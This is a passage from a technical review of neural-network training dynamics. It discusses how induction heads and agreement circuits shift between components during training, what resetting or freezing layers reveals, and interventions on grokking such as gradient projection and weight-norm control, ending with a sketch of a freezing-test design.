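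A head could lose its induction attention pattern and still contribute to the circuit. In Pythia, three early induction heads became attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text. Disabling them together lowered accuracy on an induction test by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed, but had no effect at the end of training. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads instead began to attend to the previous occurrence of the current token. One of them no longer counted as an induction head by its attention score, but disabling it still lowered the finished model's accuracy by 3.1 points, when that accuracy was only about 4% to 5%.

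An early measurement also couldn't be used to predict which heads would remain induction heads. Xu estimated how many dimensions each head's output occupied, using a measure similar to RankMe. In Pythia's strongest final induction head, this number rose from 2.6 to 27.4 by about 0.5 billion training tokens, before the head passed the induction threshold at about 6 billion. But the number also rose in heads that later dropped out, then fell as they lost the induction pattern.

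*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found a similar change of roles in a model with 14 million weights. Early in training, disabling one head harmed the model's ability to interpret ambiguous words, and later, disabling the neighboring head harmed it.

The same thing happens with grammar. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tested models on choosing between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". Pythia 1B learned to do this between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Its accuracy was 99% at step 2,000 and 95% at the end of training.

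At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues replaced each head's output with an average and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb disappeared. They also replaced the output with the head's output for the same sentence with the subject switched between singular and plural, and measured how far the preference moved toward the other verb. The table gives the smaller of the two effects, with layers and heads numbered from zero.

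| Step | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49% | 31% | Under 4% |
| 8,000 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 143,000 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

The analysis was repeated on ten versions of Pythia 410M trained from different seeds. Between step 2,000 and the end of training, the set of the three most important heads changed in every version, and the most important head changed in six of the ten.

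### Why a localization needs a training step

Suppose a researcher examined only the finished Pythia 1B, identified head 7 of layer 13 as the main carrier of agreement, and froze it from the start in a new run with the same initial weights. Agreement would probably still appear by step 2,000, because that head contributed little at that point and became important only later. The researcher might then conclude, without good evidence, that the transition did not depend on any particular head.

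The opposite error is to conclude that freezing head 7 of layer 15 moved agreement to head 7 of layer 13, because that head carries it at the end of training. The same move happened without a freeze, and a single control run may not show how much its timing normally varies. Runs from different initial weights cannot be compared head by head, because a head's number doesn't indicate its role. At step 2,000, the main agreement head was different in each of the ten versions of Pythia 410M.

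Localizing a transition to something other than a head may give a result that holds for longer. Singh and colleagues found three subcircuits that recurred across five initializations. In Pythia 1B, Yao and colleagues identified 21 MLP neurons that, at step 18,000, carried most of the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. All 21 had already been in the larger set at step 8,000, and 18 were still in the set at the end of training. Many of the neurons stayed in use while the main route from them to the verb moved from one head to another.

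## What does resetting a layer of a trained network reveal?

In the simplest reset, a researcher returns one layer of a finished network to its values at an earlier checkpoint and, without further training, measures how much worse the network performs. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang and colleagues did this with image classifiers and found that many layers could go back to their random starting values with almost no harm to performance. Because the test uses a finished network, it can't show whether those layers needed to change during training.

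### Critical and ambient layers

Write θₗ(t) for the weights of layer l at step t, and suppose that training ends at step T. The test evaluates a network with the weights

θ₁(T), …, θₗ₋₁(T), θₗ(s), θₗ₊₁(T), …, θ_D(T),

where D is the number of layers and s is an earlier step, often 0. Zhang and colleagues call layer l *ambient* if performance barely drops and *critical* if it drops substantially. They set no exact threshold because the contrast was usually sharp. The 2022 journal version of the paper, also by Zhang and colleagues, uses "robust" instead of "ambient".

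In their small digit classifier, only the first layer was critical. Resetting the upper layers did less damage when the network was wider, and more when it was trained on the harder CIFAR-10 images instead. Whether a layer is critical therefore depends partly on how much spare capacity the network has.

VGG networks, which are convolutional and have no residual stream, had more critical layers, again near the input. In ResNets, which are divided into stages, critical layers appeared throughout the network but tended to be in the first block of a stage. That block changes the shape of the data, so the connection around it can't simply copy its input. Most other blocks could even be given new random weights with little harm, probably because the residual stream carries the input past them. More blocks were critical when the smaller ResNets were trained on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10.

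A group of layers may not be ambient even if each layer in it is. Resetting nearly all the blocks of a 152-layer ResNet at once gave poor results, but resetting every other block did much less damage.

### Why distance does not predict damage

Zhang and colleagues also measured how far each layer had moved from its initial values. They used the Euclidean distance, divided by the square root of the number of weights, and the largest change in any single weight. In the digit classifier, neither distance clearly matched the damage from resetting a layer. The researchers considered whether the first layer was critical because gradients grow as they pass back toward the input and so move it more, but that should have produced a gradual trend with depth, not a sharp difference between the first layer and the rest.

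The results for larger networks were mixed. In a 16-layer VGG network, some individual weights in the upper layers changed a lot during training, but these layers were ambient, meaning that resetting them did little damage. The Euclidean distance between a layer's initial and trained weights roughly tracked the damage. In a 50-layer ResNet, the correlation between distance and damage was weak, and adding weight decay and batch normalization made it less clear.

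Distance is a poor guide because it ignores direction. If training doubled an attention layer's query matrix and halved its key matrix, both would have moved a long way, yet resetting the layer would not change its output at all. Near the end of training, when a layer's gradient is small, a small displacement Δ from the final weights raises the loss by about

½ΔᵀHₗΔ,

where Hₗ is the layer's Hessian block. A displacement of 5 in a direction with curvature 0.01 adds 0.125 to the loss, while a displacement of 0.1 in a direction with curvature 100 adds 0.5. Curvature along the path back might therefore predict small resets better than distance does, but a reset to the initial values is usually too large for this approximation.

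Resetting layers to an earlier checkpoint can do less harm than resetting them to a later one. In ResNets trained with weight decay and batch normalization, returning many layers to their values after the first epoch did more harm than returning them to their initial values. On CIFAR-10, some layers were further from their initial values after one epoch than at the end of training. The damage from a reset therefore doesn't simply measure how much a layer has learned since the checkpoint.

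### Where a network memorizes wrong labels

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) compared resets with a gradient measurement. They tested earlier studies' suggestion that memorization happens in the last few layers, using two ResNets and a small vision transformer on three image datasets. They gave 10% of the training images randomly chosen wrong labels, which a network can reproduce only by memorizing them.

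They first split each layer's gradient into a part from the correctly labeled images and a part from the mislabeled ones. No layer stood out, because in every layer the mislabeled tenth of the images contributed about as much to the gradient as all the others together. In a nine-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the two parts also pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity below −0.75 for most of the time the network was memorizing.

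This even pattern is less informative than it looks. A layer's total gradient is the sum

gₗ = gₗ(correct) + gₗ(mislabeled),

and Maini and colleagues found that the total was much smaller than either part. Whenever that is true, the two parts must nearly cancel, so they must have similar lengths and opposite directions. The comparison could therefore have come out much the same in every layer, wherever the network stored the wrong labels.

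The researchers then reset one layer or group of layers at a time and measured accuracy separately on the two kinds of images. Resetting the final layers had little effect on accuracy for the mislabeled images. The critical layers varied with the model and the dataset. In the 50-layer ResNet, for example, the third group of layers mattered most on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The layers that were critical for mislabeled images were also critical for correctly labeled ones, so they may have been important for classifying images in general.

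The networks reproduced fewer than 20% of the wrong labels before epoch 30 of 50, so most of the memorization came later. Yet resetting a single layer to its values from before epoch 30 did not lower accuracy on the mislabeled images. The networks therefore depended on their later changes as a whole, but not on the changes in any one layer.

In a third test, Maini and colleagues reset one layer of the nine-layer ResNet to its initial values, froze the others, and retrained the layer only on correctly labeled images. For most layers, accuracy on the mislabeled images returned to nearly 100% even though the retraining did not include them, so the frozen layers must have kept the information about those images.

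This test is conclusive only when accuracy returns. When the researchers retrained the fifth layer on MNIST, accuracy on the mislabeled images rose above 70% and then fell below 10%. The layer had found a different solution for the correctly labeled images, so the low final accuracy doesn't show that the wrong labels had been stored in that layer.

| Test | Last layers | Other layers |
|---|---|---|
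| Compare gradients | Not singled out | None singled out |
| Reset without retraining | Little damage | Some critical, depending on the model and dataset |
| Reset, then retrain on correct labels | Mostly redundant | Mostly redundant, with some inconclusive failures |

In all three tests, memorization was not confined to the last layers. But the gradients did not predict which layers would be critical when reset. Maini and colleagues concluded that memorization is spread over several layers and depends on the task and the model.

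Silencing individual neurons or channels gave a clearer result than working with whole layers. On average, silencing about five was enough to change the network's answer for a mislabeled image, compared with about 16 for a correctly labeled one. These neurons were scattered across layers. The researchers could also choose where memorization would happen by reserving certain neurons for particular images during training, so the task alone does not determine where a network stores what it memorizes. Silencing the reserved neurons afterward reduced accuracy on the mislabeled CIFAR-10 images from 99.3% to 3.1%, and on the correctly labeled training images from 99.9% to 90.8%.

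### Results for transformers

In transformers, resetting the first layer often does the most harm. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, reinitialized one MLP at a time in a 12-layer GPT-2 language model and in a vision transformer, without training either model further. Reinitializing the first MLP did far more harm than reinitializing any later one. Among the later MLPs, the middle ones tended to matter more than those near the output.

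Newly initialized weights are usually small, so a reinitialized MLP adds little to the residual stream. Reinitializing an MLP is therefore close to removing it. The first MLP may matter so much because every later layer has learned to use a residual stream that includes that MLP's output.

*First Attentions Last* (2025) found a similar pattern for attention in GPT-2 models with 774 million and 1.5 billion weights. Removing the first attention layer raised perplexity far more than removing any other. The gradient with respect to a layer's attention output was also largest in the first layer. However, both results may reflect the layer's position, since a change there affects every later layer, and neither shows that the first layer drove a transition during training.

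A network can also recover from seemingly severe damage with further training. In further experiments on five text datasets, Tran and colleagues reinitialized one arbitrarily chosen MLP and then fine-tuned the model. On AG News, a news-topic classification dataset, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 76.6% after reinitialization and rose to 90.7% after fine-tuning. On Penn Treebank, a language-modeling dataset, the loss rose from 4.52 to 6.97 and then fell to 4.46. They don't report results for an undamaged model given the same extra training, so that training alone may explain the slight improvements.

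*Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (Wietrzykowski, 2026) provides newer but weaker evidence from a language model. Wietrzykowski replaced each layer of SmolLM2, a 30-layer model with 135 million weights, with the average of its two neighbors. Replacing layer 11 (counting from zero) raised perplexity from 22.6 to more than 14,000, while replacing layer 17 lowered it slightly. In a separate test, Wietrzykowski added noise to one layer and retrained only that layer for 200 steps. For layer 11, retraining lowered perplexity from 4,323 to only 176.

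The ranking of layers depended on the kind of damage. Averaging layer 24 with its neighbors more than doubled perplexity, but adding noise to it raised perplexity only to 26.8. Wietrzykowski measured perplexity on just ten sentences and could not use averaging to test the first and last layers, because each has only one neighbor. The result for layer 11 therefore doesn't contradict the first layer's special role in GPT-2.

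What a reset removes also depends on the weights that training started from. In *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, Matsoukas, Fredin Haslum and colleagues (2022) reset layers in vision transformers and convolutional networks that they had fine-tuned on medical images. Fine-tuning had started from weights trained on ImageNet, so a reset undid only the fine-tuning. An ambient layer in such a network may have learned a great deal from ImageNet, just not from the medical images. Using several methods, they found that vision transformers reused their ImageNet features mainly in the early layers.

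### Needed by the finished network or needed for the transition

Resetting a layer of a trained network to its weights from step s tests whether the network needs what that layer learned after step s. A claim about a transition concerns whether the transition would have failed or come later without that learning. The answers can differ because the other layers cannot adjust to a reset made after training.

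In the two-weight model, training from a = b = 0.1 ends at a = b = 1. If we then reset a to 0.63, its value when the product was 0.4, the output falls to 0.63, which is 37% too low. The finished network therefore depends on the later change in a. But if we freeze a at the same point during training, b grows to 1.58 to compensate, and the product reaches 0.5 only 11% later than usual.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference in ResNets. The table shows test error for ordinary training and for three changes to the residual blocks, except the first in each stage: resetting one block after training (averaged over blocks), freezing all these blocks at their initial values from the start, and removing them all before training.

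| Network and dataset | Ordinary training | One block reset afterward | All frozen from the start | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.4% | 9.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 8.7% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.7% | 38.5% | 44.4% | 41.5% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.7% | 32.4% | 35.8% | 41.5% |

Resetting all these blocks together in a trained ResNet-152 severely hurt its performance on CIFAR-10, but training with all of them frozen at their random initial values raised the error by less than one percentage point. The trained network relied on what the blocks had learned, but the other layers could have learned the task almost as well without it. On ImageNet, removing the frozen random blocks made ResNet-152 perform worse and ResNet-50 perform better.

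Testing only the finished model can also lead to the opposite mistake, which is to miss a component that helped earlier in training but is no longer used. In Singh and colleagues' Omniglot model, first-layer heads initially reduced the loss by writing directly to the output. By the end of training, removing this direct contribution while leaving the second layer's attention and value vectors intact lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%.

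Language models have the same problem. A test at the end of training would make the three early induction heads in Pythia 1B that later became attention sinks look unnecessary. Xu found that the overlap between early and final induction circuits was small and changed little with the definition of an induction head, staying between 0.2 and 0.5 as the required attention varied from 30 to 100 times the uniform level.

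### Resetting a layer before the transition

A researcher can test whether a transition needs what a layer has already learned by resetting the layer while the network is still on the plateau and then continuing training. If the layer has learned nothing the transition needs, the transition should come at about the usual time. If the layer holds all the network's hidden progress, the delay should be about as long as the training that the reset undid.

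In the two-weight model, the product grows from 0.01 to 0.05 by t = 0.83, with little effect on the loss. Resetting a to 0.1 at that point and continuing training delays the product's crossing of 0.5 from t = 2.30 to t = 2.63. This delay of 0.33 is about 40% of the time elapsed before the reset, because b keeps the growth it had made. Resetting both weights delays the crossing by the full 0.83.

Freezing a from the start delayed the same transition thirtyfold. Resetting it had a much smaller effect because a can learn again. A reset tests how much the transition depends on what the layer has already learned, while a freeze tests how much it depends on what the layer would learn next.

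In a real network, part of any delay comes from repairing the mismatch between the reset layer and its neighbors. Plantinga and colleagues dealt with a similar mismatch when they exchanged layers between speech models. Before measuring how fast a model relearned German, they trained only the first and last fully connected parts of the exchanged layers on French for 2,000 steps, so that the layers fitted together again. Similar training after a reset, before measuring relearning, could separate repair from relearning, provided it doesn't also teach the layer what the reset removed.

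A higher learning rate does not necessarily help a reset layer catch up. When *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (2020) tried a rate five times as high for reinitialized layers of BERT during fine-tuning, the results varied more and were no better on average.

Researchers who reset layers during training usually do so to improve the final network. *Reset It and Forget It* (2023) repeatedly resets the last layer so that the network adapts better to new tasks, and *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues, 2023) studies whether reinitialization improves generalization. No one appears to have published an experiment that uses gradients or curvature to select a transformer layer, resets that layer to earlier values just before a transition, and measures when the transition then happens.

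Two experiments reset individual induction heads rather than whole layers. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a language model with 160 million weights from learning to copy. Each time a head's prefix-matching score passed 0.3, they reinitialized that head and continued training. The model formed about three times as many heads with scores above 0.25 as an ordinary model did. When they also cleared the optimizer state of the reinitialized heads, training stalled and the scores rose in every head, perhaps because of the oversized steps that can follow such a reset.

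The extra heads suggest that the model could keep rebuilding the function as long as copying reduced the loss. But each reset came after a head had begun to match prefixes, so the experiment doesn't show what the model needed to learn before that. It also didn't reinitialize other heads equally often for comparison, so some of the increase could be a general effect of repeatedly disturbing the model.

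*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) instead reinitialized weights before induction heads had formed. It took six partly trained models and continued training each one in four ways.

| Reinitialized before training continued | Models that formed induction heads |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 6 |
| Query and key weights | 6 of 6 |
| Value and output weights | 0 of 6 |
| Whole block | 6 of 6 |

The value and output weights are a good matched control because a standard attention layer has as many of them as query and key weights. Reinitializing the query and key weights raised the average induction score from 0.26 in the untouched models to 0.70, while reinitializing the value and output weights left it at 0.25. The general disturbance of reinitializing weights therefore can't explain the increase.

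The old query and key weights were holding the transition back, and replacing them allowed it to happen. The experiment therefore locates an obstacle to the transition, not something the model had to learn first. The model didn't need its learned value and output weights either, since induction heads formed just as reliably when the whole block was reinitialized.

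## What if the transition depends on no single layer?

A transition could depend on a direction in weight space, meaning a combined change that can involve every weight, rather than on a single layer. It could also depend on a property of the whole network, such as the total size of its weights. In the two-weight example, the negative curvature that ends the plateau comes from an off-diagonal entry of the Hessian, which involves the weights of both layers. Several experiments from 2026 tested such possibilities by intervening on grokking in small networks, mostly on modular arithmetic.

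### When the order of two steps matters

Suppose that a network takes one gradient step on a batch of data A and then one on a batch B, ending at the weights θ_AB. Taking the steps in the opposite order leads to θ_BA. The *commutator defect* is the distance between the two results, relative to the lengths of the steps:

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖).

For small steps this is approximately

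‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖ / (‖g_A‖ · ‖g_B‖),

where H_A and H_B are the Hessians of the loss on the two batches. If the loss surface has no curvature, the order makes no difference and D is zero.

For example, suppose a single weight starts at θ = 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the losses are ½(θ − 1)² for batch A and 1.5(θ + 1)² for batch B. Training on A and then B gives θ = −0.23, while B and then A gives −0.17, a difference of 0.06. The first steps of the two orders have lengths 0.1 and 0.3, whose product is 0.03, so D = 0.06 / 0.03 = 2.

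Besides curvature, the defect D depends on the two batches and the size of their gradients. If the batches were identical, D would be zero on any loss surface. If the gradients shrink while the curvature stays the same, D rises, so shrinking gradients could explain part of a rise after memorization.

In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Yongzhong Xu measured the defect in two-layer transformers with 290,000 weights. The networks were trained on six operations modulo 97 and grokked four of them (a + b, a − b, ab and a² + b²) after about 1,900 to 3,400 steps. In all 12 runs on these four operations, the defect rose at least tenfold 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%.

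### Keeping only the main directions of an earlier run

Xu saved the attention matrices every 100 steps of an ordinary run, then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which the weights varied most. Two directions for each query, key, value and output matrix in both layers gave a 16-dimensional subspace.

Xu then trained new networks and changed their gradients from step 500, after memorization. If g∥ is the part of the gradient inside the subspace and g⊥ is the rest, the optimizer received

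g∥ + (1 − s) · g⊥.

As a control, Xu did the same with 16 random directions.

| Strength s | Directions from the earlier run | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.75 | Grokking delayed, by 600 to 800 steps at 0.75 | Less than 50 steps' difference |
| 1 | 0 of 12 runs grokked | No grokking |

In a separate test on addition, Xu tried to increase the defect by pushing the weights every 50 steps along the direction in which θ_AB and θ_BA differed. The pushes were 50 to 500 times as long as a gradient step. All 27 runs, including those with random pushes, still grokked at about step 3,200. Xu concludes that grokking requires the gradient outside the subspace, and that raising the defect is not enough to cause it.

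The total failure at s = 1 has a simpler explanation. The subspace contains only attention weights, so the MLPs, the embedding and the output layer, which hold more than half of the network's weights, received no gradient. If weight decay stayed on, it would also have shrunk those weights to about 8% of their size by step 3,000. A projection built from a successful run can therefore remove most of the solution along with the curvature, and the failure doesn't show which removal caused it.

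The partial removals are also hard to interpret, because the altered gradient equals

(1 − s) · [g + (s / (1 − s)) · g∥].

Adam cancels the constant factor in front, leaving the ordinary gradient with its part inside the subspace enlarged, fourfold at s = 0.75. A random subspace of 16 dimensions contains less than 1% of the length of a typical gradient over 290,000 weights, so the random control barely changed the gradient at partial strength. The comparison still shows that overemphasizing the main directions of an earlier run delays grokking by 20% to 25%.

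The pushes are also weak evidence unless measurements confirm that they raised the defect, because moving the weights along the direction in which the two results differ does not necessarily make later steps depend more on their order.

### Removing a few percent of the gradient

In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) removed smaller shares of the outside gradient from networks that learned two or three operations at once. The table shows when a network trained on addition and multiplication grokked addition. Each setting had one run of at most 50,000 steps.

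| Share of outside gradient removed | Step at which addition grokked |
|---|---|
| 0% | 14,100 |
| 1% | 18,100 |
| 3% | 23,500 |
| 7% | 42,600 |
| 10%, 15% or 25% | Not by step 50,000 |
| 50% | 36,900 |

The results are too noisy to support Xu's suggestion that grokking returned at 50% because spare weights give the network other routes to a solution. Removing 1% of the outside gradient is nearly the same as enlarging the inside part by 1%, yet the network learned addition 4,000 steps later. In two ordinary runs with the same seed and weight decay, the three-task network learned addition at steps 25,600 and 30,500. The paper also reports a run of the two-task network, apparently with the same settings and seed, in which removing 25% only delayed grokking to step 23,700.

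The failed runs may also have ended before the network had time to grok. With 7% removed, the network needed 42,600 steps to grok, so a somewhat longer delay at 10% would have exceeded the limit. Similarly, the three-task network took 50,100 steps on average with 7% removed and did not grok within 60,000 steps with 10% removed.

Xu's paper shows how a few directions can involve the whole network. Xu rebuilt trained two-task networks by starting from their initial weights and adding only the main directions of the training path. Between 5 and 10 directions were enough for more than 90% accuracy on both tasks. But reducing the change in every matrix to rank 64, half the full rank, lowered accuracy to chance. The directions therefore changed the matrices at full rank. The small number of directions is less surprising than it seems, because a single straight line always connects a network's initial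 weights to its final ones.

### The same interventions on commands and parentheses

In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) tried similar interventions on two other tasks. In SCAN, an encoder-decoder transformer with 1.5 million weights turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In Dyck, a transformer with 150,000 weights, trained on only 50 sequences, outputs the number of open parentheses at each point. The table gives the approximate step at which each network grokked.

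| Intervention | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,500 to 17,500 | 2,900 |
| Repeated noise at right angles to the gradient | 8,500 | About 40% sooner |
| One large push along the commutator direction | Not within the limit | 1,500 |
| Outside gradient removed | 28,500 | 4,500 |
| Penalty on the outside gradient | Not within the limit | Delayed |

The results for modular arithmetic did not fully carry over to Dyck and SCAN. Removing the outside gradient delayed grokking on both tasks but did not prevent it. Attempts to increase the defect had made no difference in modular arithmetic, but they seemed to speed up grokking on Dyck and, in the milder form, on SCAN.

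Most of these differences are within the range of ordinary runs. At the same learning rate, three unaltered Dyck runs in the paper grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500, so 4,500 steps is not clearly a delay. Three unaltered SCAN runs grokked between steps 6,500 and 7,200, sooner than the supposedly accelerated run at 8,500. Xu describes that run as 32% faster than the fastest baseline, but 8,500 is only 11% below 9,500. The SCAN run that took 28,500 steps is the best evidence of a real effect, since it is well outside both sets of ordinary runs. Oddly, the penalty, which Xu calls the softer method, stopped grokking on SCAN, while removing the outside gradient only delayed it.

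The push on Dyck cut the time to half that of the fastest ordinary run, which is harder to dismiss. But the push and the noise may both have helped by moving the network off its plateau, without the defect playing any special role. A model that treats grokking as a random escape would predict this.

### A warning without a cause

A rising defect preceded grokking on all three kinds of task, but the defect also rose 30- to 50-fold in the two modular operations that never grokked. It eventually rose 500-fold or more in the operations that did grok, but early in training Xu could not tell the two groups apart. One SCAN run grokked without any rise that met the criterion.

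The time between the defect's rise and grokking also varied greatly. At the lowest learning rate for modular arithmetic, the defect rose about 128,000 steps before grokking, within the first 5% of the training needed to reach it. A signal that early shows that something is changing but is little help in predicting when the model will generalize.

Direct measurements of the Hessian in the two-task networks show more clearly that negative curvature can occur without grokking. With weight decay of 0.1, the most negative eigenvalue averaged about −17 and every run grokked. Without weight decay, it averaged about −50 and no run grokked. Xu interprets negative curvature as necessary but not sufficient for grokking. These runs support the claim that it is not sufficient, since the networks that failed to grok had stronger negative curvature. Showing that it is necessary would require removing the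 negative curvature without changing the rest of training, which the gradient projections did not do.

In the two-task and three-task networks, one measurement also singled out the first layer. Xu multiplied the query and key matrices in both orders and measured the size of the difference, W_Q W_K − W_K W_Q. Its peak was 1.6 to 2.4 times as high in the first layer as in the second in all six runs. But rotating a head's queries and keys together changes this difference without changing any attention score, so the measurement has the same weakness as scale-dependent curvature. Xu did not test the measurement by freezing or resetting either layer.

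### Exchanging the size and direction of the weights

Truong (2026), in *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, treated all of a network's weights as one long vector,

θ = r · u,

where the norm r is its length and u is a vector of length one that gives its direction. Truong took two networks, A and B, that had not yet grokked, combined the norm of one with the direction of the other, and continued training. The networks were one-layer transformers learning addition or multiplication modulo 59. There were ten pairs for each task, and no network appeared in more than one pair.

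These networks can solve the task using different sets of frequencies. Truong compared the frequencies in the embedding at the end of training and calculated a *lean*, which is the similarity to B's final circuit minus the similarity to A's. A positive lean means the circuit is more like B's.

| Weights at the start | Lean, addition | Lean, multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| A's direction, B's norm | −0.719 | −0.719 |
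| B's direction, A's norm | +0.478 | +0.725 |
| Random direction at the matching angle | −0.031 | −0.051 |

The final circuit followed the network that supplied the direction in all 40 cases. The random control tests whether turning A's weights by the same amount, toward nothing in particular, would also produce B's circuit. A completely random direction would be almost at right angles to A's, which is further away than B's direction is. Truong therefore chose random directions at exactly the angle φ between A and B:

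u_random = cos φ · u_A + sin φ · w,

where w is a random vector of length one at right angles to u_A. The lean stayed near zero, so the turn had to be toward B specifically.

A network with B's direction and A's norm is B with every weight multiplied by the same number. In half of the 40 cases, then, a rescaled A ended with A's circuit, and in the other half a rescaled B ended with B's. The experiment shows that the overall size of the weights did not determine the circuit. It does not separate the direction from the rest of what B had learned, because the direction contains all of it.

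Mixing the two directions was more informative. Truong turned A's weights gradually toward B's, keeping the norm fixed. The final circuit stayed like A's at first, then switched to B's over a narrow range. On addition, networks with a large norm switched after 24% to 30% of the turn, and those with a small norm after 64% to 89%. Truong concludes that a large norm makes a circuit easier to overwrite. But large-norm networks were also further from grokking, and the pairs were chosen for their difference in norm, so the networks that switched early may have had less developed circuits than their partners.

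The norm had a modest effect on when grokking happened. Giving A the norm of B moved A's delay about 30% of the way toward B's. For example, if A would have taken another 4,000 steps to grok and B another 10,000, A with B's norm would take about 5,800. When Truong exchanged the norm of only one group of layers, the effect vanished, no matter which group it was.

If no single layer appears to matter, the cause may be spread across the network, or the effect of each layer may be too small to detect. For example, a 30% effect divided equally among the embedding, attention, MLP and output layer would leave 7.5% for each.

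Exchanging the direction of just the attention, the MLP or the output layer could pull the final circuit toward the donor's, but exchanging all three together had a weaker effect than exchanging one. With only three pairs per task, this is at most a hint of redundancy. The embedding can't be tested this way because the lean is calculated from it.

### Holding the total size of the weights

A single change in the norm may have had little effect because training soon undid it. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) instead rescaled all the weights after every step to keep their norm constant. Their main network was an MLP without attention that learned addition modulo 59. They first measured the norm at which ordinary runs grokked, then held the norm in other runs at multiples of that value.

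| Norm held at | Median steps until grokking |
|---|---|
| 0.85 times the usual value | 1,492 |
| The usual value | 4,077 |
| 1.15 times | 13,426 |
| 1.30 times | 27,925 |

Over most of this range, a 10% higher norm roughly doubled the time to grokking. Rescaling the whole network once changed that time by no more than about 15% compared with an ordinary run, and shrinking one group of weights once by 20% changed it by no more than about 3%. An intervention that lasts one step could therefore fail to reveal a cause that acts throughout training.

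These results also weaken the earlier finding, from *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, that transformers did not grok while their norm was held constant, because those transformers might have grokked with longer training. At a learning rate of 0.001, the one used in the table, none of the networks held at 1.30 times the usual norm grokked before step 20,000, but at least 12 of 16 had done so by step 30,000.

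The effect of the weight norm depends on the architecture. In a one-layer transformer without normalization, holding the norm at 1.15 times its usual value raised the median time to the transition from 6,608 to 73,966 steps. With normalization, holding the norm of any one group of weights delayed the transition at most about twofold, and the delay was similar across groups. Truong and colleagues also describe an experiment by Verma on a transformer with normalization, in which reinitializing attention heads changed how they later specialized, but limiting the norm to a matching value did not. On sparse parity, the task of computing the parity of a few selected bits, the delay at high norms only partly reappeared.

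*What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) traces most of the norm's effect to the size of the logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Large logits push these probabilities toward zero or one, which leaves little gradient. When the experimenters kept the norm high but divided the logits by a constant to restore their usual scale, about 85% of the delay disappeared. The mechanism differed for networks trained on squared error.

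Freezing any large layer could delay grokking through its effect on the logits, because in a network without normalization, doubling the weights of any one layer roughly doubles the logits. Truong and colleagues did not test this, because in their networks without normalization they held only the total norm fixed and let its distribution among the layers change.

### Changing representations and attention

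Other experiments changed the vectors a network computes instead of its weights. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* reports that the final vectors of a one-layer transformer came to occupy fewer dimensions before the model grokked. To prevent this loss of dimensions, the researchers replaced 10% of each training example's vector with the vector of another example.

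| Condition | Runs that grokked | Average step |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 10 of 10 | 14,360 |
| Mixing | 10 of 10 | 19,420 |
| Mixing, with the usual weight norm imposed | 28 of 30 | 22,664 |

The delay in the last row shows that mixing did not work only by changing the norm. But mixing also corrupts the information the output layer uses, which could slow learning even if the number of dimensions didn't matter. A control would need to add similar interference without keeping the vectors spread out. The same loss of dimensions occurred in MLPs that never grokked. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) found that changing the dimensionality of representations could make grokking up to 52 times faster, while stronger interventions delayed or prevented it.

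Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026), in *Grokking as Structural Inference*, argue that grokking in a transformer requires two conditions at once. Attention must select the tokens that determine the answer, and the MLP's weights must be small enough to prevent memorization but large enough to compute the answer. They controlled the two conditions separately in a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 113. When they controlled the MLP's weight norm but forced attention onto irrelevant tokens, test accuracy stayed at chance. With correct attention but no control of the norm, accuracy improved but didn't become perfect. The network generalized fully only when both conditions held.

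The first failure was inevitable because a network that attends only to symbols such as the plus sign never receives the numbers it has to add. The second failure is better evidence that attention alone was not enough.

Hidajat and colleagues proved that the gradient on the attention scores is at most proportional to the square root of the training loss. Once the MLP has memorized the answers, the loss is close to zero and attention receives almost no gradient, even though it still has to change. In their experiments, this gradient fell by orders of magnitude after memorization. Grokking came sooner when they added a separate loss term that pulled attention toward the two numbers, and sooner still when the pull was stronger. Researchers who rank the parts of the network by gradient norm during the plateau could therefore place attention near the bottom even when it is the part delaying the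 transition.

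## How should a freezing or resetting test be designed?

Many of the doubts about the experiments described so far come from avoidable weaknesses, such as too few runs, an unsuitable control or a time limit that was too short. A test that avoids them could look like this:

```
before the test:
    fix the measurement, the rule that picks the flagged layer,
        the definition of the transition and the step limit

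for each random seed:
    train normally past the transition, saving the weights,
        optimizer state, schedule and position in the data
    apply the rule and record the flagged layer
    for each starting step and length of freeze:
        return to the checkpoint at the starting step
        continue with the flagged layer frozen
        continue with each matched control layer frozen instead
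        stop each run at its transition or at the step limit
    score every head in every run
```

A reset test works the same way, except that the reset happens once and has no length.

### Fixing the flag first

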